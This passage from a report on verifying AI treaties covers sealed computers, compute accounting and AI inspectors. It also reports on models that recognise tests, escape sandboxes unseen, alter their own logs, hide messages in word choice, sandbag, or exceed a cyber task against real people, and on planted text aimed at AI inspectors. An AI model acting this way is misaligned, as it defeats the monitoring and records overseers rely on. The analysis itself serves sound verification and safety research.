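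The certificate does not show whether the input was misleading. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a trusted computer can prove which website a weather report came from, but not that it is raining. A developer could similarly load a harmless model into the sealed computer and keep the dangerous one elsewhere.

Fingerprints are meant to prevent this substitution. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or make another file with the same one. A developer that hands over a fingerprint therefore commits to one version of the file without showing anyone the file.

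The whole check works roughly like this:

1. Both sides examine the checking program and agree to use it.
2. While the developer's chips are working, equipment at the data centre takes fingerprints of the code, the data and the results. The inspectorate receives only the fingerprints.
3. Weeks or months later, the inspectorate picks some of the records at random.
4. The developer loads the original files into the sealed computer, which recalculates their fingerprints and rejects any file that does not match.
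5. The program repeats part of the work or tests the model.
6. The developer checks that the outgoing message is no longer than agreed, then lets the verdict out. The operators wipe the computer's memory.

The inspectorate may need to keep secrets too. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) points out that a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that saw the questions in advance could also train the model to pass the test. The inspectorate would therefore load its questions into the sealed computer without showing them to the developer.

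There are two main ways to build the sealed computer. One uses confidential computing, a set of security features on some commercial AI chips that certify which program ran and encrypt data so that outsiders can't read it. The other relies on guards and locked doors. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectorate supplies the computers and protects them from tampering, while the host controls the room around them. The host's guards watch the screens and search people as they leave, and a metal cage can block radio signals. At Votkinsk, inspectors and hosts used a similar arrangement for the storeroom that neither could open alone.

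A spying device could also be hidden in the equipment that takes the fingerprints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. A piece of optical fibre with no electronics splits the light carrying data into and out of the data centre, so each side can process an identical copy on its own computer. The paper also describes a gateway that removes signals a fingerprint would not catch, such as a message hidden in the timing of the data.

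This makes the spying reported in Iraq harder to repeat. UNSCOM could not see inside the relays that American technicians maintained, whereas a strand of glass has no room for an antenna. But the inspectorate's fingerprinting computer still receives the raw data, so the host has to control everything that leaves that computer.

### Checking one training run

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer declares a run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The developer says it used 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. At that speed the run would have taken 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. The developer saved a copy of the model every 1,000 seconds, which divides the run into 10,000 segments, and the inspectorate has a fingerprint of every copy. These figures are invented but realistic in size.

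The inspectorate begins by checking that the declared work happened. For a randomly chosen segment, the sealed computer loads the saved copy, the code and the next batch of training data. It repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the sealed computer has 1,000 chips of the same kind, each segment takes about five and a half hours.

If a fraction f of the segments is fake, the chance that n random checks all miss the fakes is about (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. After 59 checks that find no fakes, which take two weeks, the inspectorate can be 95% confident that fewer than one segment in 20 is fake. Lowering that limit to one in 100 takes about 300 such checks and ten weeks.

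Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly when repeated, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The program must allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to keep false results within that allowance. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the rounding differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. They also warn that the existing defences are rules of thumb, so somebody may find a new way to fake a result.

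A developer might declare work it never did in order to explain what its chips were really doing. The inspectorate therefore has to compare the declared work with the time the chips were busy. The declared run accounts for this many chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour:

H = C / (P × u)

C is the declared number of operations, P is the theoretical maximum number of operations a chip can perform in an hour, and u is the share of that maximum that went into useful work. Suppose each chip's maximum is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. The developer's stated speed then implies that u is 40%, and the run accounts for about 56 million chip-hours. Power meters show that the chips were busy for 125 days, or 60 million chip-hours.

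That leaves about 4 million chip-hours unexplained. Even if the developer secretly used them to extend the same run, the total would be about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is within the limit. But if the code was more efficient than the developer admitted and u was really 50%, the declared run would have needed only 44 million chip-hours. The cluster could then have performed 1.08 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 125 days, which is over the limit.

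The verdict therefore depends on u, which outsiders find hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues note that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. To be safe, they suggest that the inspectorate assume a high value. An honest developer with inefficient code would then look suspicious and would have to explain itself, probably by revealing more.

Finally, the sealed computer tests the finished model for forbidden abilities. If all goes well, it reports only that the files match their fingerprints, the sampled segments can be repeated, the total is within the limit and the model passes its test, so the inspectorate learns almost nothing about how the developer trains its models.

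None of this would reveal a second cluster hidden inside a mountain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a similar system, leaves hidden data centres out of its scope and describes the solution as more political than technical. To find one, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory or rely on whistleblowers and national intelligence.

### An AI inspector inside the box

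A fixed program can repeat a calculation, but its designers cannot anticipate every way a developer might disguise its work. A developer might add unused calculations to the declared code, then claim chip-hours for them without running them. Or it might rewrite genetic sequences to look like ordinary text before training a model on them, and a program that searches for the letters normally used for such sequences would miss them.

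Baker and colleagues compare fixed tests with human and AI auditors. A human auditor who notices something odd can invent a new test, but will also remember the code. One extreme remedy they mention is to keep volunteer auditors physically isolated. An AI agent could also follow up a suspicion, and the operators could erase its memory afterwards.

The inspectorate would load the AI model into the sealed computer alongside the developer's files. The model could read the code, run small experiments and write further tests, but its notes would stay on that computer. At the end, it would choose from a fixed list of answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a system an "evaluations bot" and suggests that rival governments might build one together, since neither would want the other's staff to handle its weights. The auditor in *Agentic Witnessing*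 works in much the same way, giving only true-or-false answers.

The host would have to trust that the sealed computer is sealed and that nobody has trained the AI model to pass on secrets through its choice of answers. The host can enforce some of this by controlling the room and the length of the message. It can also insist on examining the checking program, though nobody can yet examine a large AI model and be sure how it will behave.

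The inspectorate, for its part, has to worry that the host will sabotage the AI model. A host that helped to build the model might have trained it to ignore certain violations. The host also supplies all the files that the model reads, and could plant text in them telling it to report compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists better resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) among the requirements for such systems. Using several models from different developers might help, but only if the same planted text did not fool all of them.

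Both sides would also need the AI inspector to be right nearly all the time. If it wrongly flagged one file in a thousand, a search of a million files would produce a thousand false alarms. People would then have to check the flagged files themselves, which would defeat the purpose of the sealed computer. UNSCOM's inspectors were experienced specialists, yet they caused a crisis over papers they seized at a food laboratory.

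### How much an answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the four verdicts on the training run carry at most four. A written report carries far more, and its readers may not notice all of it. If the AI inspector writes a 1,000-word report and can choose between two equally natural expressions, such as "large" and "big", at every second word, those choices alone could carry a hidden message of 500 bits.

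About 49 bits are enough to specify any spot on the Earth's surface to within a square metre, so a 500-bit report could contain the locations of ten secret sites. It could instead contain a strong encryption key, which is typically 256 bits long. Llama 3.1's weights take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight, so smuggling them out would take about 13 billion such reports.

A limit on answer length therefore protects a model's weights very well but short secrets much less well. An AI inspector that gave one dishonest yes-or-no answer a day could pass on an encryption key in less than nine months. Honest answers can also give away too much if the inspectorate chooses the questions freely. With 20 questions of the form "Was the run larger than this?", it could narrow down the run's size to one part in a million of the possible range. So the two sides need to agree on the number and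 kind of questions as well as the form of the answers.

If the inspection reported only a guilty verdict, the accused government would also face a charge based on evidence it cannot examine, as Iran complains it does. Here, the inspectorate could not examine the evidence either.

Baker and colleagues describe intermediate options, in which auditors receive a fixed amount of information beyond the verdict. In the training example, the sealed computer could report which of the 10,000 segments failed. That takes 14 bits and would let the two sides argue about 17 minutes of training instead of the whole run. Human inspectors could then examine that segment under managed access.

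Whole-lab inspection has no comparable limit. Its agents exist to bring suspicious files to human inspectors, who can then read them in full.

### What works now

The simplest methods don't require waiting for new equipment. If the host agrees, inspectors could already count chips, install cameras, interview staff and read logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews in less than a year.

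Harack also describes a demonstration of confidential computing by the nonprofit OpenMined, the AI company Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The participants inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today for commercial models. But it was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, so Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets.

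Baker and colleagues cite a report in which the chip maker Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Some chip flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million advanced AI chips, roughly the number the leading supplier, Nvidia, shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

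Separate monitoring devices avoid that expense, because data centres could add them to the chips they already have. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside would cost between 0.2% and 1.5%, and would probably have to rely on random samples.

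*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from June 2026, combines several of these ideas into a system for existing data centres. The inspectorate would pick random samples from records the developer has already committed to. Several different computers would then repeat the sampled work, so that a hidden flaw in one would not decide the result.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might build the separate monitoring devices within months. The neutral data centre is less advanced, since nobody has worked out in detail how to protect it from every government involved. The five-year forecast depends on governments paying for the work. Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main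 types of monitoring hardware. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties.

A secure computer would still be only as useful as the tests it runs. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 update from the institute that published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warns that AI abilities are growing faster than evaluators can learn to measure them. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, and the computer would then certify a misleading score even if it ran the test correctly.

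*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that AI inspectors would be able to do confidential work of this kind in one to four years. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough. By August 2026, AI Frontiers was treating agents that search a company's files as an ordinary tool. Finding evidence in honest records is easier than finding it in records that a government has prepared to fool the agent, and an arms inspector has to be able to do both.

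## How AI-run inspection could serve espionage

An AI inspector able to detect a violation in falsified records could also learn much else from them. All four routes from inspection to espionage have a counterpart when an AI model does the inspecting, but the comparison with human inspectors fails in a different respect for each.

| Route | With human inspectors | With an AI inspector | Where the comparison fails |
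|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised collection | UNSCOM relied on American, British and Israeli analysts | The inspectorate relies on a few companies for its model | The inspectorate can run a copy of the model itself |
| Spillover | A recording of a plant's guards also picks up an air-defence battery | A search of a laboratory's files also turns up its research methods | Software can read everything the host hands over |
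| Covert collection | A technician hides an antenna in a camera relay | Somebody trains a hidden task into the model | The task travels to every site, but the information still needs a way out |
| Leak | A clerk copies a customer list | A thief copies the inspectorate's records, or the AI inspector | A host can practise deceiving a stolen inspector |

### Whose model does the inspecting?

UNSCOM used other countries' analysts because it had none of its own. An AI inspectorate would probably have to borrow its model too, since few companies can train the best ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make some of the most capable models, are all American. A Chinese host could therefore be inspected with tools from a country it distrusts, as Iraq was.

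Unlike Washington in the 1990s, the suppliers would also be subject to inspection themselves. UNSCOM never had to inspect American weapons plants, but an AI agreement would have to cover the companies that make the best models. OpenAI might have to open its files to a model from Anthropic, which would worry OpenAI.
Having one of OpenAI's own models do the inspection instead would worry everyone else.

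The inspectorate would have one advantage over UNSCOM, which had to send its tapes abroad because the analysts were there. If the supplier hands over the model's weights, the inspectorate can run the model on its own computers, and the supplier need never see a host's files. The inspectorate can also run the same files through another company's model and compare the answers.

The supplier might well refuse to hand over its model's weights, because they are its most valuable possession and an inspectorate would be a tempting target for thieves. It might instead offer access over a network, as it does to ordinary customers, but then the host's files would pass through the supplier's computers. The supplier would hold the raw material, as the NSA did in 1998. An inspectorate could avoid this problem by using a model whose weights anyone can download, but it could not learn from the weights everything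 the developer trained the model to do.

The inspectorate would have to go back to the supplier for each new version of a borrowed model and test it again. If it kept the same model for two years, it might be searching records that a host had prepared with the help of a much better one.

### Spillover without tired analysts

The British analysts grew tired of UNSCOM's recordings, which gave Iraq a little protection. If an inspection recorded 5,000 hours of conversation, one translator working 40 hours a week would need almost two and a half years to hear it all. A thousand copies of an AI model, listening at normal speed, would need five hours. A host that gives files to an AI inspector should assume the inspector will read all of them.

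To decide whether a computing job broke the rules, the AI inspector must work out what the job was for, so it learns which experiments failed and which ones the company is counting on. If it reads code to look for a banned training method, it may notice a security flaw as easily as a violation. Delivery records and cooling plans help it count chips, but they also show which parts of a building an attacker would need to destroy.

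Human inspectors learn such things too, but they see one site at a time and forget much of what they see. Copies of an AI inspector that shared their notes could compare every laboratory covered by the agreement. They might notice that a company in one country had already solved a problem that a company in the other had spent a year on. Neither company would know this, so the inspectorate would hold a valuable secret that no host had disclosed.

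The inspectorate could prevent such comparisons by using a fresh copy of the AI for each site and forbidding the copies to share information. It can't divide a human inspector's memory this way. But a developer might split a banned training run among a dozen small data centres, and isolated copies would each see only a small training job.

### Hidden tasks

Someone who helps train a model might teach it to watch for things the agreement does not cover, such as mentions of a military customer, and to signal them in a way that only an accomplice would recognise. This is the closest counterpart to the antennas reportedly hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays. Technicians had to enter Iraq to install those, whereas the inspectorate would bring the hidden task to every site by installing the model.

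A suspicious host can open a metal housing and look for a transmitter, but it can't read a model's purposes from its weights in the same way. However, a model in a sealed computer has almost no way to send information out, whereas an antenna in a relay network could both collect information and send it home. AI agents inspecting a whole lab would have far more opportunity to hide a message, because they would write to human inspectors at length.

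The inspectorate could also test the model before deploying it. It might invent a thousand laboratories, fill some with military secrets but no violations, and see what the model did with the secrets. Each copy of the model can take the test with no memory of earlier tests, whereas a human inspector would remember the first one and behave carefully the next time.

Models have become good at recognising tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on this in December 2026, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of its runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. AISI found that models sometimes behaved differently under monitoring, though suspecting a test does not always change a model's behaviour. A hidden task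 that stayed inactive during tests would be very hard to find.

### Spying that nobody ordered

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they ran. It described the incident as one of several across the sector.

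An AI inspector could overstep in a similar way. If told to find undeclared chips, it might break into a military network because some of the chips could be there. This does not fit any of the four routes well, since nobody would have planned to spy. The host would still find a foreign intruder in its network and reasonably suspect that a government was behind it. Everyone the host questioned could truthfully deny ordering the break-in, but the host could not rely on those denials because a guilty government would also deny it.

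AISI was testing its agents' ability to attack computers, so its experience probably overstates the risk from an inspector that only reads files. An AI inspector on a sealed computer would have no network to break into. But whole-lab inspection requires agents with accounts on a company's live systems, and they would work in conditions much closer to those in which AISI's agents went wrong.

### Theft from the inspectorate

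An AI model has no personal or financial ties to a government, so in that sense it is less likely to leak information than Roger Richter, who wrote to the American mission about Iraq's reactor while he worked for the IAEA. But people would still run the computers, and one administrator with access to the stored records might copy more in an afternoon than a disloyal inspector could photograph in a career.

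Some of those records would concern individuals. *Article IX* of a model treaty, published online alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, suggests placing auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviewing researchers. The inspectorate could also track where people who had worked on banned research were living and working. A note on the same page cites David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge budget. An up-to-date list of such people would be valuable to an intelligence service that wanted to recruit or kill them. Iran has already made an unproven accusation of this kind against the IAEA.

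A host might also steal the AI inspector. According to the IAEA, Iran obtained questions that inspectors planned to ask. A host with a copy of the AI could prepare more thoroughly, by running it on doctored records and editing them until it flagged nothing. Governments could not do this with a human inspector such as David Kay.

This makes it harder to reassure the host. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials examined the Americans' equipment before use, and a host would want to examine an AI inspector just as thoroughly. But letting the host run the model freely would give it all the practice it needed. The inspectorate could limit those trials, or choose at random among several approved models on the day of the inspection, though a host might still prepare for all of them.

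### What logs and erasure can prove

An inspectorate can record every file an AI inspector opens and every word it writes, whereas it must rely largely on a human inspector's own account. But these logs show what the AI worked out only if it has to write down its reasoning.

Until recently, models mostly had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Monitors read this text, called a chain of thought, to catch models doing something wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December results, found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

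AISI measured one of these properties by giving models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. These times are estimates of difficulty, and AISI was not testing inspection. But much of what interests an intelligence service takes less than 40 minutes to work out. An AI inspector might read six months of electricity records, infer when a laboratory would finish its next model, and write only that the records were in order. Its log would be complete but would not reveal the inference.

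A monitor that checks only a log of actions can miss things too. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI tested Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

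An AI inspector might also interfere with the log. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter records of their own activity, though their reasoning revealed the attempts. METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with that reasoning. An inspectorate should keep its logs on equipment that the model cannot change.

Someone has to review an AI inspector's records. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, reported in autumn 2026 that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. An inspectorate would probably give this job to another AI model, which the host would also have to trust. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one advanced model to watch another as typical practice.

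Logs are still useful. AISI considers monitoring valuable when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, and models struggled to keep a forbidden subject out of their written reasoning over tens of thousands of words. A log can also prove that an inspector opened a file without permission, but it is much weaker evidence that the inspector learned nothing from the files it was allowed to open.

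Erasure deals with that problem more directly, because an inference does no harm if nobody receives it. Wiping everything is fairly simple in principle. A model's weights need not change during an inspection, so the operators can delete its working memory and start the next one with a clean copy.

Forgetting selectively is harder. An inspectorate might want its AI inspector to remember a new method of cheating but forget the drug company's data it was reading at the time. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, tried something similar with Gemma 3, a small model from Google. Removing one exchange from the model's stored memory of a conversation worked better than telling the model to forget it. But an attacker could still sometimes distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, because later entries might carry traces of it. This small experiment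 on conversations is weak evidence about the largest models, but it suggests that an inspectorate should wipe the whole memory and store lessons about cheating separately, in a form the host can read.

Erasure also conflicts with logging. A full log of what an AI inspector read is another copy of the host's secrets, and Ramesh notes that copies in outside logs need their own deletion. If the inspectorate destroys the log, it can't investigate a later accusation of spying, but if it keeps the log in its own building, someone could steal it. The IAEA solved a similar problem by letting hosts keep sensitive drawings on their own premises. A host could store the full log in the same way, while the inspectorate keeps a digital fingerprint of it that would reveal any changes.

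### When both governments receive everything

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that takes a different approach to leaks. It would give the United States and China everything the inspectorate receives. Neither government would have to wonder what the other was getting, unlike France and Russia, which had to wonder about UNSCOM's arrangements with Washington.

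That would be a lot of information. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the inspectorate would watch many ordinary businesses and universities as well as the leading AI companies. At first, its inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips.

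Open sharing would remove one motive for covert collection, since neither the United States nor China would need an agent inside the inspectorate to learn its findings about the other. But a government that received its rival's chip counts and power records might also want the model weights, which the inspectorate would not collect, and an inspector's regular access to the data centre would help it get them. Other countries would have fewer ways to learn the inspectorate's findings, because only the United States and China would initially sit on its governing council.

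Spillover would become routine. If inspectors looking for a banned training run came across a better way to design chips, the rule would entitle the other government to hear about it, whereas the same disclosure by an IAEA inspector would be a leak. Scher and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive information and the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, but accept them because they think the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction. Someone who thought that risk remote would find the plan much less attractive.

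The rule could also discourage governments from supplying intelligence, which the draft relies on to locate hidden chips. Suppose China told the inspectorate about a secret American data centre. If the rule covered the tip, the United States would receive it too and might work out who had revealed the site. Carnegie and Carson's findings on the IAEA suggest that governments would share less with a body that passed everything on.

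*Article X* of the model treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* is more protective. Inspectors are to give the governing council "only what information is pertinent to the treaty," and the inspectorate must guard state and commercial secrets. The article also protects whistleblowers' identities. The host and the government requesting a challenge inspection must both approve the team, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. No country would face more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

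Somebody would have to decide what was relevant, and a government that saw only the selected material could not be sure the selection was fair. UNSCOM had the same problem with the edited transcripts it got from the NSA. Using an AI filter to make the selection would only shift the distrust to whoever built it.

The danger of open sharing would depend mainly on what the inspectorate collects. If it collected little more than chip counts, fingerprints and verdicts from sealed computers, two rivals might be able to share all the data. If it inspected whole labs, open sharing would let each government see the other's best research.

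### A quarrel over unpublished research

No AI system has yet inspected a foreign laboratory, so nobody knows how often a host would suspect one of spying. A dispute that began in September 2026 gives some idea of how the suspicion might start. A researcher had used a company's AI model, and the company then announced a result close to his team's unpublished work.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its AI model, Claude, had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial system used for gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) stated that Claude had worked with only high-level direction from the company's scientists.

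Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished information with Claude. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that Claude also had access to some of the team's files on Google Drive and its messages on Slack. He worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models, but said he could not tell whether it had contributed to the discovery. The newspaper's headline about a stolen discovery overstated his claim.

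Anthropic denied it, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. The company also knew of no published work describing the system. Others could have reached the same result independently, since earlier studies had identified the main enzyme. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who was on neither team, said that "many of us know about these systems."

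The dispute does not prove that Anthropic misused confidential work, and a single case that made the news cannot show how common such suspicion is. But Mestre had chosen to use Claude and could stop at any time. A host state dealing with a rival's AI inspector would have more to lose and would probably be quicker to suspect it.

Mestre stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He told his interviewer that researchers needed clear rules on how long companies keep their data, explicit consent instead of vague default settings, and a firm separation between what a model reads while working and what it learns from in training. He also wanted users to be able to check which connected services an AI agent could reach. A host state could ask for much the same protections.

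None of this would settle an existing dispute. An outsider would have to search Claude's training data to check Anthropic's denial, and that data is itself a trade secret. A sealed computer could in principle search the data for Mestre's files and report only whether it found them. It would detect a copied file, but not an idea that somebody passed on in conversation.

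## Would governments and AI companies accept AI inspectors?

Mestre stopped using Claude once he no longer trusted what happened to his data, but a government or company that came to distrust an AI inspector might not be free to stop the inspections. A state that has lost a war, or that depends on foreign chips, may have to accept inspection on whatever terms it is offered. A rival power would accept inspection only if it could inspect the other side in return. A company has to obey its own government's rules, though it can lobby to shape them.

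### States under pressure

Iraq admitted inspectors when it feared an attack or hoped for relief from sanctions. The design of the inspectorate mattered much less. Iraq dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM in 2000, then let it in in 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. A weak state would probably treat AI inspectors the same way, admitting them under threat and accusing them of spying when the threat eased. Some of the accusations might be pretexts, as some of Iran's accusations may have been.

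No country could force inspectors on the United States or China the way the Security Council forced them on Iraq. But the United States can attach conditions to chip exports, which gives it some power over countries that want American chips. China's reaction to an American chip in 2025 suggests how a strong buyer might respond to such conditions.

The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in mid-July to allow it again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 and provide supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely as already mature.

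Lawmakers did plan to track and restrict advanced chips. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give exporters of advanced chips six months to add a way to check each chip's location. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House. One of them, Bill Foster, had also told Reuters that he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a valid export licence.

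A chip's location can be checked without a tracking beacon, by timing its reply to a message. A server in a known place sends the message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels only 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to go both ways. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The check reveals roughly where the chip is but gives nobody the power to turn it off. But a suspicious buyer would have to trust the supplier that the software running the check did nothing else.

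Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, and the Chinese regulator had published no evidence of any. In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, added that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. A week later, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. These devices were separate from the chips, so the report did not support the charge against the H20, but it gave Chinese buyers another reason to distrust American hardware.

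That month the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop production. China had other reasons to reject the chip. It wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had boasted that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best product. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location-checking software for its chips that customers could choose to install.

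The accusation against the H20 remains unproven, and China's behaviour is consistent with both a fear of spying and a wish to promote its own industry. Whatever the motive, Washington could not use the chip as leverage once China was prepared to do without it. A country with no chipmakers would find it harder to refuse. Making inspection a condition of sale might therefore work on many smaller states but not on China.

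### Rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors in 1987, when they were roughly equal in nuclear strength and each could examine the other's equipment. If the United States and China followed that precedent, each would want to learn about as much as it revealed. That balance would be hard to arrange. American companies have the strongest models, so they would lose more to an inspector who reads code, while a count of China's chips might show how far behind it was or how many it had obtained despite export controls.

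Khrushchev feared that inspectors would discover Soviet weakness, and China may have a similar worry. It has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

American officials have sent mixed signals about international checks. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI." An international inspectorate would need some of the authority he rejected, though a treaty between two governments might not.

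The day before, President Trump had promised the UN General Assembly an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the ban on biological weapons. The proposal was notable because the United States had rejected a system of inspections for that ban in 2001. Trump did not explain who would run the AI system or what data foreign laboratories would have to give it.

For years, China has called for new talks on verifying the same ban. Its 2023 initiative on AI governance favours testing AI according to risk and respecting each country's sovereignty, and in July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Chinese officials could carry out risk-based tests on Chinese models without admitting foreign inspectors.

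The US and Chinese governments began talking more about AI in the autumn of 2026. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

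On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later the talks had not started. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

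An incident channel is more like a hotline than an inspection, because each government decides what to tell the other. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than four weeks before Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection. Assessing models before release could move the two sides closer to inspections if each had to prove its results to the other, but each could instead test its own models and announce that they had passed. In these accounts of the talks, neither government offers to admit the other's inspectors.

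### "They will steal it anyway"

Whole-lab inspection would let American and Chinese officials read the files of each other's AI companies. Its advocates at AI Frontiers argue that this would do the companies little harm, because foreign governments can already steal their secrets. Researchers change jobs, publish their findings and post breakthroughs in company chat channels. A government could also bribe or coerce employees, exploit flaws in networking software or plant spyware in equipment before delivery. The advocates expect that if one country raced ahead, its methods would leak and its rival would catch up.

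This argument is somewhat persuasive. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 was secure enough to reliably stop criminal syndicates or its own disloyal staff, let alone a foreign intelligence agency.

But a thief may get only part of what a company has. Someone who breaks in through a supplier's software might reach staff messages but not the source code, which whole-lab inspectors would be entitled to read from the start. The company can also cut off a thief's access once it discovers the theft, but it could not cut off the inspectors' access without breaking the agreement.

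A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose a new training method gives a company an advantage for 12 months before everyone knows it. If a rival's spies obtain three in ten such methods, after nine months on average, the rival gets an average of 0.9 months' use per method (0.3 × 3). An inspector who reads about every method within a week gives the rival almost 12 months' use, about 13 times as much. If the spies instead obtain nine in ten methods after one month, the rival gets 9.9 months' use, and the inspector gives only about a fifth more than that. The argument for whole-lab inspection holds only if real spies do about as well as in this second case.

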